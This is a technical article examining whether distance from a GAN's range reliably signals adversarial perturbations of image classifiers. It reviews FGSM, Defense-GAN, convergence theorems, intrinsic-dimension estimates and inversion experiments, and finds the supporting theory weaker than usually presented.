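# Distance from a GAN's range as a sign of adversarial manipulation

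## Adversarial examples, GANs and the claim that links them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn to produce artificial data resembling real data. "Adversarial" refers to an attacker in the first term and to a contest between the two networks in the second. Since 2017, several research groups have tried to use GANs to protect classifiers. They train a GAN on ordinary data, treat the set of everything it can produce as an approximation of where real inputs lie, and measure how far a new input is from that set. If ordinary inputs lie close to the set and altered ones lie farther away, this distance can be used to detect the alteration, and replacing the input with the nearest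 generated one may undo it.

### Adversarial examples

Most of this research concerns images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in 784-dimensional space. A legitimate input x is one that comes unaltered from the same source as the training data. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of small changes to the pixels of x.

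Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest δ that makes a classifier return a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied, they found an adversarial version of every image they tried that was hard to distinguish from the original. The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

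Whether a perturbation counts as slight depends on how one measures it. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change in any single pixel. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 (0.1 times √784), while shifting one pixel by 0.1 gives 0.1 in both. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that all fall below that step. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since a human observer also notices how many pixels change. Whichever norm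 they use, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow the attacker.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which also comes from Goodfellow and his co-authors:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J(x, y) is the loss the classifier is trained to minimize, for an input x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most ε would raise it more.

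The shortcut works even though real networks are not linear. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got one neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their demonstration on a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, an ε of 0.007 was enough to cause a misclassification. That value corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling. The attacker has to know the classifier to compute the gradient. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and any defence around it. Attackers without that access can train a substitute network and attack it instead, because adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

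### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of a generator G and a discriminator D. The generator takes a latent code z, a short list of k random numbers that usually come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and turns it into an input with n numbers, where k is much smaller than n. The discriminator receives both real and generated inputs and estimates the probability that each is real. Ian Goodfellow and others, who introduced GANs in 2014, trained the two networks against each other on a single objective:

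min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real inputs x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. Training adjusts D to raise the total by giving real inputs probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0. It adjusts G to lower the total by producing outputs that D gives a high probability.

GANs of this kind proved hard to train. In the Wasserstein GAN, which Martin Arjovsky and others proposed in 2017, the discriminator returns a score without upper or lower limit in place of a probability, and the logarithms disappear:

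min over G, max over D:  E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The maximisation is restricted to functions D whose output cannot change faster than their input. The maximum is then the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated data, which is the smallest average distance that generated points would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. This distance shrinks as the generated data approach the real data, even while the two do not overlap, so the generator has a usable gradient from the start. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), the best-known attempt to defend classifiers in this way, uses the Wasserstein variant for its stability.

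Both objectives compare averages over whole distributions. Neither includes a term for the distance between a given real input and the nearest generated one, so training can reduce that distance only as a by-product.

### The range, the distribution over it and the data manifold

The range of the generator is the set of all its outputs, G(z) for every possible z. The distance of an input x to the range is

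d(x) = min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖

usually in the ℓ2 norm. Inversion is the search for a code that attains this minimum, and projection is the replacement of x by the output that inversion finds. With k = 2 and n = 3 the range would be a curved sheet hanging in a room, and d(x) the length of the shortest line from a point in the room to the sheet. A sheet has no volume, so a point chosen at random in the room will practically never lie on it. The same goes for any generator with k smaller than n. Even legitimate inputs should rarely fall exactly on the range of a real generator, so a useful test has to ask how far off an input is.

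The range includes every output the generator can produce, however unlikely. Suppose that k = 100 and the codes are drawn from a standard Gaussian. Nearly all codes then have a length close to 10, and a code of length 30 will never come up in practice. Its output still belongs to the range, and an inversion that searches over all codes may end there. An input can therefore have distance zero from the range even if the generator would never produce it by sampling.

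Distance to the range is also a substitute for distance to the data manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define a manifold as a smooth object that resembles flat space up close, so that a fixed number of coordinates is enough to describe position around each point. That number is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, and the number of coordinates of the surrounding space is the ambient dimension. The surface of the Earth, for instance, has intrinsic dimension 2 in an ambient space of dimension 3. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional real data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension.

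Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, acknowledge that the manifold hypothesis is controversial for natural images. They repeat two observations in its favour: small changes in brightness or contrast turn any image into a very similar one, and randomly chosen pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use a looser version in which the data occupy several separate manifolds of different dimension. In their illustration, a handwritten 1 varies only in its tilt, while an 8 can also vary in its proportions.

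Nobody has direct access to the data manifold, so the GAN's range serves as a substitute. That range depends on a finite training set, a training run that never reaches its theoretical optimum, and a value of k that the designer chose in advance.

### How many dimensions image data have

Pope and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring images. In m dimensions, the number of data points within radius r of a given point grows in proportion to r^m, so they could estimate m from the distances between an image and its first few neighbours. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a GAN in which only ten latent entries could vary. The true dimension therefore could not exceed ten, and the estimates settled around ten.

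Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, estimated dimension from neighbour distances and the angles between neighbours, calibrating both against simulated data of known dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. They proved that very near the manifold, the direction of noise removal is perpendicular to it. One can therefore add a little noise to an image many times and count the independent directions of noise removal to find how many dimensions lead off the manifold. Subtracting that count from the number of dimensions in pixel space gives the dimension of the manifold.

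| Dataset | Numbers per image | Neighbour distances, whole dataset (Pope and colleagues) | Distances and angles, single classes (Huang and colleagues) | Diffusion model, single classes (Stanczuk and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 14–20 | 66–152 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | – |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | – |

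The ImageNet pixel count is for the images Pope and colleagues used. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) supports the higher figures for MNIST, with values between 66 and 120 for the ten digits, but its method closely follows the diffusion approach, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

The lowest and highest estimates of intrinsic dimension for MNIST differ by a factor of more than twenty, and the true value is unknown. Methods that rely on neighbour distances tend to underestimate when the dimension is high, because with a limited number of samples even the nearest neighbours are far away. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work reporting that the method of Pope and colleagues severely underestimates the dimension. A successful check of that method at ten dimensions is weak evidence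 that it works at a hundred. Kamkari and colleagues found that their diffusion-based estimator gave different values on natural images depending on the network architecture. Estimates also depend on how the data are prepared. When Huang and colleagues normalised the contrast of the koala pictures in ImageNet, one of their estimates rose from 25 to 72.

All the estimates are below the number of pixel values, and those for colour photographs are far below it. The case for low dimension is weaker for MNIST than people usually present it, since 152 dimensions is about a fifth of the 784 pixel values. The disagreement between the estimates also affects the choice of k, because a generator with k latent numbers has a range of at most k dimensions. A code of 128 numbers, the length in the GAN that Pope and colleagues used, would be ample for MNIST if the neighbour-based estimates are right, but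 too short for some digits if the diffusion-based ones are.

### Three claims in one assumption

The assumption that distance to the range exposes an attack contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Legitimate inputs have a small d(x).
2. Adversarial examples have a larger d(x) than legitimate inputs.
3. The gap is wide and reliable enough to act on, whether by rejecting an input or by classifying its projection.

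A generator might reproduce ordinary digits very well, but an attacker might still find misclassified digits that it reproduces just as well. Or adversarial examples might lie farther from the generator's range on average, but too slightly to stand out from the normal variation among legitimate inputs.

Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to the GAN's range. By the triangle inequality, d(x + δ) is at most d(x) + ‖δ‖₂, so a perturbation can increase the distance by at most its own length. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25 on MNIST has an ℓ2 length of at most 7. With ε = 0.007 on an image of 150,528 numbers, the limit is about 2.7. Legitimate inputs also have a representation error η, the distance that remains even when inversion is perfect. If η were the same for every image, one could set the detection threshold above it. But generators reproduce some images better than others, and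 where η varies by more than the length of the perturbation, a single threshold cannot separate legitimate and adversarial inputs well.

FGSM picks its direction using only the classifier's gradient, not the generator, so finding that FGSM examples lie far from the generator's range does not show that other adversarial examples do. Against a white-box attacker, the defender needs every adversarial example within the perturbation budget to lie far from the range, because the attacker can search for the closest one.

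### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of attempts to explain why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but are almost never drawn at random. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity instead. When an input has many dimensions, tiny changes that all push a network's output the same way add up. They still agreed that networks fail at points with low probability under the data distribution.

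In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described adversarial examples geometrically rather than in terms of low probability. They observed that sampled data extend only over a submanifold of image space, while the class boundary (the surface at which the classifier switches from one answer to another) continues beyond it. The boundary can separate two classes of data perfectly and still lie so close to them that a short step off the submanifold crosses it. For linear classifiers, they showed that the boundary can tilt towards the data along a direction in which the data hardly vary, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

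Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used this picture as a working assumption for detection. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation must push an image off the manifold, because moving along the manifold can change what the image truly shows and the perturbation does not. This doesn't follow, because some movements along the manifold may also leave the true class unchanged. For example, a digit 7 can lean a little further and remain a 7.

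Feinman and colleagues foresaw that an adversarial example may leave the manifold of its own class and land very near that of the wrong class, where it is hard to detect by distance. They therefore combined their density measure with a second signal, the classifier's uncertainty. On MNIST the two together reached an area under the ROC curve of 92.6%, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. However, they measured density in the classifier's last hidden layer, so the result does not directly concern distances between images.

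*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) considers on-manifold adversarial examples as well as off-manifold ones. Malinin and Gales argued that a small perturbation will probably take an image off the manifold, but that some natural images the classifier gets wrong lie close to images it gets right. No classifier can eliminate these errors entirely, because overlap and noise in the data limit its accuracy.

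Defences based on the same idea appeared alongside these explanations. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) passes each input through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, to move adversarial examples back towards the manifold of legitimate ones. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2019; first version December 2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues described a procedure they called invert-and-classify. It searches for the latent code whose output is nearest to the input, rejects the input as "unnatural" if that output is too far away, and otherwise classifies the output in place of the input. By the 2019 revision, they no longer recommended the procedure and kept it only as a target for their own attack.

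Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2018, likewise classifies the projection, but without the rejection step. They argue that because training encourages G to imitate the training data, one can expect that "legitimate samples will be close to some point in the range of G" and that adversarial samples will be further away. They could cite a convergence result about GAN training for the claim about legitimate samples, but only a hypothesis for the claim about adversarial ones, namely that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training data. Their GAN had trained only on unperturbed images.

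## Why GAN training should place real data near the range

The claim that legitimate inputs have a small d(x) is based on what a GAN would learn under ideal conditions. If the generated data had exactly the same distribution as the real data, the generator could produce whatever the data source produces, and real inputs would lie on its range or right next to it. Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa) supports this reasoning with a theorem and a lemma. Neither applies well to the generators people use in practice, but a simpler argument supports most of the conclusion.

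### What the training objective rewards

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best possible outcome of the contest between the two networks. Let p_data(x) be the density of real inputs at a point x, meaning their probability per unit of volume there, and let p_g(x) be the density of generated inputs. For a fixed generator, the point x contributes

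p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x))

to the objective. This expression is largest at

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Where real inputs are three times as dense as generated ones, for example, the best discriminator returns 0.75. Putting D* back into the objective leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. C(G) therefore lies between −1.39 and 0, and it reaches its minimum only if the generated data follow the real distribution exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that this result requires a discriminator that can be any function and a generator that can represent the data distribution.

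Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that training converges to this minimum, provided that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that every update improves the objective. In their proof, training adjusts the density p_g directly, and the objective is convex in p_g, so it has no local minima other than the global one. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and they acknowledged that this introduces multiple critical points, so the guarantee no longer holds.

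### The theorem about distance

Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, turned this into a statement about distance to the range. They were working on compressed sensing, the reconstruction of an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. An earlier result had shown that, with high probability, a GAN-based reconstruction is off by at most six times d(x), plus allowances for noise and an imperfect search. They wanted to show that d(x) itself becomes small. If G_t is the generator after t training steps, their Theorem 1 states that

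E[min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖₂] → 0 as t → ∞

where the average E runs over real inputs x. The theorem has four conditions:

- G and D have enough capacity to represent the data.
- D reaches its optimum for the current G at every update.
- Every update of G improves the objective.
- The training inputs come from a continuous distribution with compact support. In the proof this means that they have a density f on input space and lie in a bounded region.

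The proof runs as follows:

1. By the convergence result of Goodfellow and colleagues, the density g_t of the generated inputs approaches f at every point.
2. Egorov's theorem, a standard result in analysis, turns this into uniform convergence everywhere except on a set B, whose volume β can be as small as one likes.
3. Outside B, after enough steps, g_t and f differ by less than some small number τ. Wherever g_t(x) is positive, some code produces x exactly, so the distance is 0. Wherever g_t(x) is zero, f(x) is less than τ, so real inputs are rare there.
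4. Only inputs in B or in these rare regions contribute to the average. No input is farther from the range than some constant C, so the average is at most C · (β + τ · V), where V is the volume of the region that holds the data. Both β and τ can shrink to zero.

Step 4 mistakenly assumes that f never exceeds 1, but a probability density can. The space of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 has volume 1, so a density that never exceeded 1 there would have to equal 1 almost everywhere, and the images would all be uniform noise. The mistake is harmless because, for any density, the probability of landing in B shrinks along with B's volume.

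A shorter argument avoids the problem altogether. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Generated inputs fall in the range with probability 1, so real inputs fall in it with probability at least 1 − TV. The others are at most C away, and therefore

E[d(x)] ≤ C · TV

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) proved in *Wasserstein GAN* that the total variation distance tends to 0 exactly when the Jensen-Shannon divergence does. The theorem would therefore follow if the original GAN converged ideally.

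Kabkab and colleagues warned that the conditions may be too strict, since bringing the discriminator to its optimum at every step may be numerically infeasible. They therefore changed the training so that it first searches for the codes that best reproduce the measurements, then updates both networks on those codes. Reconstruction errors were consistently lower than with an ordinary GAN, which suggests that ordinary training had left the range farther from the data than it needed to be.

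### Lemma 1 of Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN uses a Wasserstein GAN, but the theorem's proof is for the original GAN objective, so Samangouei and colleagues added a lemma. It states that a generated distribution is optimal for the Wasserstein objective if and only if p_g(x) = p_data(x) for all x, except possibly on a set of zero Lebesgue measure (zero volume). In their proof sketch, they write the objective as the integral of (p_data(x) − p_g(x)) · D(x) and set D to 1 wherever p_data is at least as large as p_g and to 0 elsewhere. The integral then equals the total excess of p_data over p_g, which is zero only if the two densities agree.

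The discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN, or critic, must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output can change no faster than its input. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 breaks this limit. Without any limit on D, the maximum would be infinite, because multiplying D by ten multiplies the objective by ten. The sketch implicitly restricts D to values between 0 and 1, so it computes the total variation distance instead. The lemma still holds for distributions with densities, because the Wasserstein distance, like the total variation distance, is zero only between identical distributions.

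The discriminator in the paper's list of network architectures ends in a sigmoid, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. Its outputs on real and generated data can therefore differ by at most 1, although two points in MNIST's pixel space can be up to 28 apart in the ℓ2 norm. A loss computed this way would understate any Wasserstein distance above 1.

### Ranges without volume

Both proofs compare densities on input space, and a generator with k smaller than n does not have one. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves this for networks built from affine layers and the usual activation functions. The range of such a network lies inside a countable union of manifolds with at most k dimensions, so its volume is zero if k < n. The proof has to use the structure of neural networks because continuity alone does not rule out a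 range with positive volume. A Peano curve, for example, is continuous and takes a single number as input, but it fills a square.

The theorem of Kabkab and colleagues is true, but it does not apply to a generator with k < n, because the density g_t then does not exist at any step of training and the condition of enough capacity can never hold. Its proof would also place nearly all real inputs exactly on the range. If real data have a density, as the theorem assumes, nearly all of them are outside the range of such a generator. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) points out that the set of all possible outputs then has probability zero under the data distribution. Its example is a generator with 512 latent numbers and roughly 3 million output numbers. The range of a generator made of rectifier units consists of a limited number of flat pieces, and the limit depends on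 the size of the network. If the data had a density, training a network of fixed size could not bring the expected distance to zero.

The lemma also does not show that real data lie near the range. If real and generated inputs each lie on a thin sheet with no volume, both densities are zero at every point off the sheets. The densities are therefore "equal except on a set of zero volume" whether the sheets coincide or lie far apart.

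The argument about the optimum still works if densities are defined using a measure suited to lower-dimensional manifolds instead of volume. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) proves the optimal-discriminator result in such a general form. But changing the measure does not help with convergence. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that two manifolds of less than full dimension practically never line up, since an arbitrarily small random shift is enough to separate them or leave only a negligible intersection. A perfect discriminator then exists, the JSD equals log 2, and C(G) stays at its worst value of 0 however close the two manifolds are. The total variation distance is 1, so the bound C · TV only limits the expected distance to at most C, which is trivial.

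They also tested this on a convolutional GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even for the 25-epoch generator, whose images already looked good. This shows that the JSD was still close to its maximum at that point. It does not prove that the generator's range is the cause, because two distributions with densities that hardly overlap could also be separated almost perfectly.

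### A bound that needs no densities

The Wasserstein distance avoids these problems, since it does not depend on overlap. Its formal definition uses pairings. A pairing matches real inputs x with generated inputs y so that each side keeps its own distribution, and

W₁ = smallest possible E‖x − y‖₂ over all pairings

Take any pairing. Each real input x has a partner y that the generator produced, so y lies in the range. The distance from x to the nearest point of the range cannot exceed its distance to this particular point, so d(x) ≤ ‖x − y‖₂. Averaging over all pairs gives E[d(x)] ≤ E‖x − y‖₂. Since this holds for every pairing, it holds for the cheapest one:

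E[d(x)] ≤ W₁

The argument does not require densities, overlap or any condition on k. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the two sides are equal. Real data are spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and the generator produces an identical segment shifted sideways by θ. The JSD is log 2 for every nonzero θ, while W₁ is |θ|, which is also the distance of every real point from the range. They also showed that on a bounded space W₁ tends to 0 exactly when the generated distribution converges in distribution to the real one. This weaker kind of convergence is therefore enough for the conclusion of Theorem 1, and a generator with k < n can achieve it.

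Adding noise to both real and generated inputs allows a density-based measure, the JSD, to bound W₁. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that W₁ ≤ 2√v + 2C√JSD, where v is the average squared length of the noise, C is the diameter of a ball that contains the noisy data, and the JSD is between the two noisy distributions. This bound is loose. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel makes the first term 5.6. With C at about 28, the second term falls below 0.5 only if the JSD is below 0.0001.

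For a detector, the average distance matters less than the number of legitimate inputs above the threshold. Markov's inequality connects the two. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches t is at most its average divided by t, and so

P(d(x) ≥ t) ≤ W₁ / t

If W₁ is 0.5 for a generator trained on MNIST, a typical difference of less than 0.02 per pixel, then at most 25% of legitimate digits lie at a distance of 2 or more from the range, and at most 10% at 5 or more. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% at a threshold of 2 would require a W₁ of 0.02 or less. Actual rates may be much lower, because Markov's inequality allows for worst cases. For example, one digit in twenty could lie at a distance of 10, perhaps because the generator never learned some style of handwriting, while all the others lie exactly on the range.

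### Why closeness to real data is not enough

The bound works in one direction only. W₁ can be large even when every real image lies exactly on the range, because the generator may produce the digits in the wrong proportions. If half of the real images are 3s and half are 8s, but 90% of the generated images are 3s, then 40% of the probability has to move from one digit to the other. If the two digits are 10 apart, W₁ is about 4.

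A more serious problem for a detector is that a range can be close to real data only because it is close to everything. A generator with k = n whose range filled the input space would have distance 0 to every legitimate input, every adversarial example and every image of pure noise. Even with a smaller k, the range can come close to every input. For example, a one-dimensional line that runs back and forth across a square of side 1, with its passes 0.02 apart, comes within about 0.01 of every point in the square. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses generators with a single latent number in its proofs that GANs can learn data concentrated around a low-dimensional set, with error rates that depend on the intrinsic dimension.

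Training does little to stop a GAN's range from including points far from the real data. W₁ weights each output by its probability, while d(x) counts every output equally, however improbable. If one latent code in a million produced arbitrary points in MNIST's pixel space, this would add at most 0.00003 to W₁. The theoretical argument that legitimate inputs lie near the range therefore doesn't support the claim that adversarial examples lie farther away.

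### Why a low training loss does not certify a small distance

Applying the bound requires knowing W₁, and the loss of a Wasserstein GAN is an imperfect estimate of it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), whose training method Defense-GAN adopted, states that minimising the loss minimises the Wasserstein distance only if the critic is optimal. The scale of the loss can also be uncertain. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the Lipschitz limit by clipping the critic's weights to a small interval, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. Clipping lets the critic's output change up to K times as fast as its input, for some unknown K, so the loss approximates K · W₁ at best.

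Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, identified two deeper obstacles, one of which is that training uses a finite sample. Their example is a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that its points have a length of about 1. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a sample from it is at least 1.1, unless the sample size grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension. Comparing samples would therefore make a perfect generator appear far from the data, while a generator that had memorised the training set would appear to match it.

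The other obstacle is the critic's finite size. A critic with p parameters cannot distinguish a distribution, to within an accuracy a, from a list of roughly p/a² points drawn from it, ignoring constants and logarithms. A generator that reproduced only such a list could therefore have a near-perfect loss. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that the generator cannot lose part of the data's variety if the critic is trained to optimality. Arora and colleagues showed that this fails when "optimal" means the best critic of a given size. More training data does not help, because the number of parameters sets the limit.

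How much this matters for d(x) depends on the dimension of the data. With a million parameters and an accuracy of 0.1, the list would have about 100 million entries. If the data fill m dimensions, the gap between neighbouring points on a list of N entries is very roughly N^(−1/m) times the width of the data. For this list, the gap is about a quarter of the width if m = 14 and more than four-fifths if m = 100. Both values of m are within the range of estimates for MNIST. But a real generator is continuous, so its range would also include the outputs between the memorised ones, and some of these might happen to lie near other real data.

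Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, replied that a critic only has to be good against the kind of generator in use. For invertible generators, they designed critics with one layer more than the generator, whose loss is at least proportional to W₁². A loss of 0.01 would then limit W₁ to about 0.1 times a constant. They proved a similar result for generators with low-dimensional output, the case relevant here. Both results involve constants that depend on the networks, and the analysis mostly assumes that some generator of the chosen kind can reproduce the real distribution exactly. On synthetic data, the loss tracked the true distance well, so Bai and colleagues suspected that GANs' lack of variety in practice comes from poor optimisation.

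Later theory is also more favourable. *Wasserstein GANs are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) constructs classes of generators and critics for which the error in Wasserstein distance shrinks with sample size about as fast as any method can achieve. According to *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025), such optimal estimators can only generate distributions with the same topology as the latent space, so they cannot fit data on a manifold of arbitrary shape. All these guarantees assume that training finds the optimum. Bai and colleagues note that practitioners balance the two networks and do not train the critic to its optimum, so the loss they report is not the quantity in the theorems.

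Showing that d(x) is small on average for real data requires less than showing that W₁ is small. The function d is 1-Lipschitz and is zero for every generated input, so it is one of the critics that an ideal training run would consider. If some critic of the chosen size came within s of d(x) for every input, the expected distance of real data from the range could exceed the best loss for that size by at most 2s. But computing d(x) requires a search over latent codes, so there is little reason to expect an ordinary critic to approximate it. Inverting real images that the GAN has not trained on is a more direct test.

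## Where the generator's range and the real data differ

Inverting real images shows directly how close the range comes to them. Such experiments have found that the range misses part of the real data, so some legitimate inputs have a large d(x). They have also found that it contains outputs unlike any real input, so an input can have a small d(x) without being legitimate. A larger range misses less of the real data but contains more of these unrealistic outputs.

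### The distance of real images

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, measured the representation error η to find out why their reconstructions from few measurements were imperfect. They first tried to reconstruct generated images, for which η is zero, and recovered them almost perfectly. They concluded from this that their search finds nearly the best latent code, and assumed that it also does so for real images. They then ran the search using every pixel of real test images that were not used to train the generator. If the assumption holds, the remaining error is representation error.

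The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 on MNIST and 0.020 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The MNIST generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE) with 20 latent variables. VAE training directly rewards accurate reconstruction, so a GAN might well do worse. The CelebA generator was a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with 100 latent variables.

Over 784 pixels, an error of 0.005 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.0. The portraits consist of 12,288 numbers between −1 and 1, so 0.020 corresponds to about 15.7, or 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every number in such a portrait by 8/255 of the brightness range moves it by only 3.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. If this perturbation is at right angles to the existing gap and the range is nearly flat nearby, the distance rises from 7.8 to √(7.8² + 3.5²), or about 8.5. A typical difference of 10% between one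 portrait's η and another's would hide this increase.

The compressed-sensing results also suggest a representation error. On MNIST, the reconstructions of Bora and colleagues stopped improving after about 100 measurements because their method could only output images in the generator's range. Lasso, a standard method without this restriction, reconstructed images more accurately than theirs when given more than 500 measurements.

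*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) compared four groups of images: the generator's training images, held-out images from the same source, the generator's own outputs, and slightly distorted training images. The table gives the median squared error after inversion, apparently averaged over the pixels. Progressive GAN is a later design that learns to generate images at increasing resolution.

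| Generator and data | Training | Held-out | Generated | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.0037 | 0.0569 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.0178 | 0.0465 |
| DCGAN, towers | 0.0796 | 0.0807 | 0.0149 | 0.0731 |
| DCGAN, MNIST | 0.0300 | 0.0275 | 0.0069 | – |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.0013 | – |

Held-out images were about as far from the range as training images, with no statistically significant difference for any of these generators. A large η therefore does not mainly reflect that an image is new to the generator. The distorted faces were farther from the range than the originals, as expected under the distance assumption for this kind of change, but the distorted towers were slightly closer.

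Generated images have a true distance of zero, so their measured errors come entirely from the search. For Progressive GAN, this error is about half the error for real images. Webster and colleagues saved computing time by limiting the iterations and starting each search only once. When they restarted the search ten times for another GAN, the share of held-out faces with a plausible reconstruction rose from 67% to 99%. Any inversion gives only an upper limit on d(x), since a better code may exist. But search error can hardly explain the CIFAR-10 result, where the error for real images was about 175 times the error for generated ones.

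StyleGAN2 provides clearer evidence because its outputs are easy to invert. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced this generator, compares images with their projections, the closest matches found by searching the generator's outputs. It measures the difference with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a trained image network. The search reproduced generated images almost perfectly, while the projections of real photographs from the training set differed clearly from the originals. One could therefore nearly always tell whether StyleGAN2 had produced an image. With the original StyleGAN, the same search often failed to reproduce even generated images.

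### Objects that GANs leave out

GANs miss some kinds of object more than others. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes. A Progressive GAN trained on church photographs produced too few people, cars and fences. To compare generators, they summarized the differences in pixel counts per class as the Fréchet segmentation distance, which is zero if the means and covariances agree. On bedroom photographs, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, the Wasserstein variant that Defense-GAN uses, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. WGAN-GP produced too few beds and curtains. StyleGAN produced the right amount of both, but still too few doors, wardrobes and people.

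These statistics cannot distinguish an object that the generator rarely draws from one that it cannot draw. Bau and colleagues therefore also inverted real photographs. They found inverting the whole generator too difficult and inverted only its later layers, G_f. Any image that G can produce, G_f can produce from some set of intermediate values, so

range(G) ⊂ range(G_f)

An image outside the range of G_f is therefore also outside the range of G. In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing entirely rather than badly drawn.

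The inclusion proves an omission only if the search covers every possible input to G_f. Bau and colleagues penalised intermediate values far from those that the early layers produce, so their reconstructions are strong evidence of an omission but not proof. Their method reproduced generated images almost perfectly, so a failed search is a less likely explanation for what is missing from the reconstructions.

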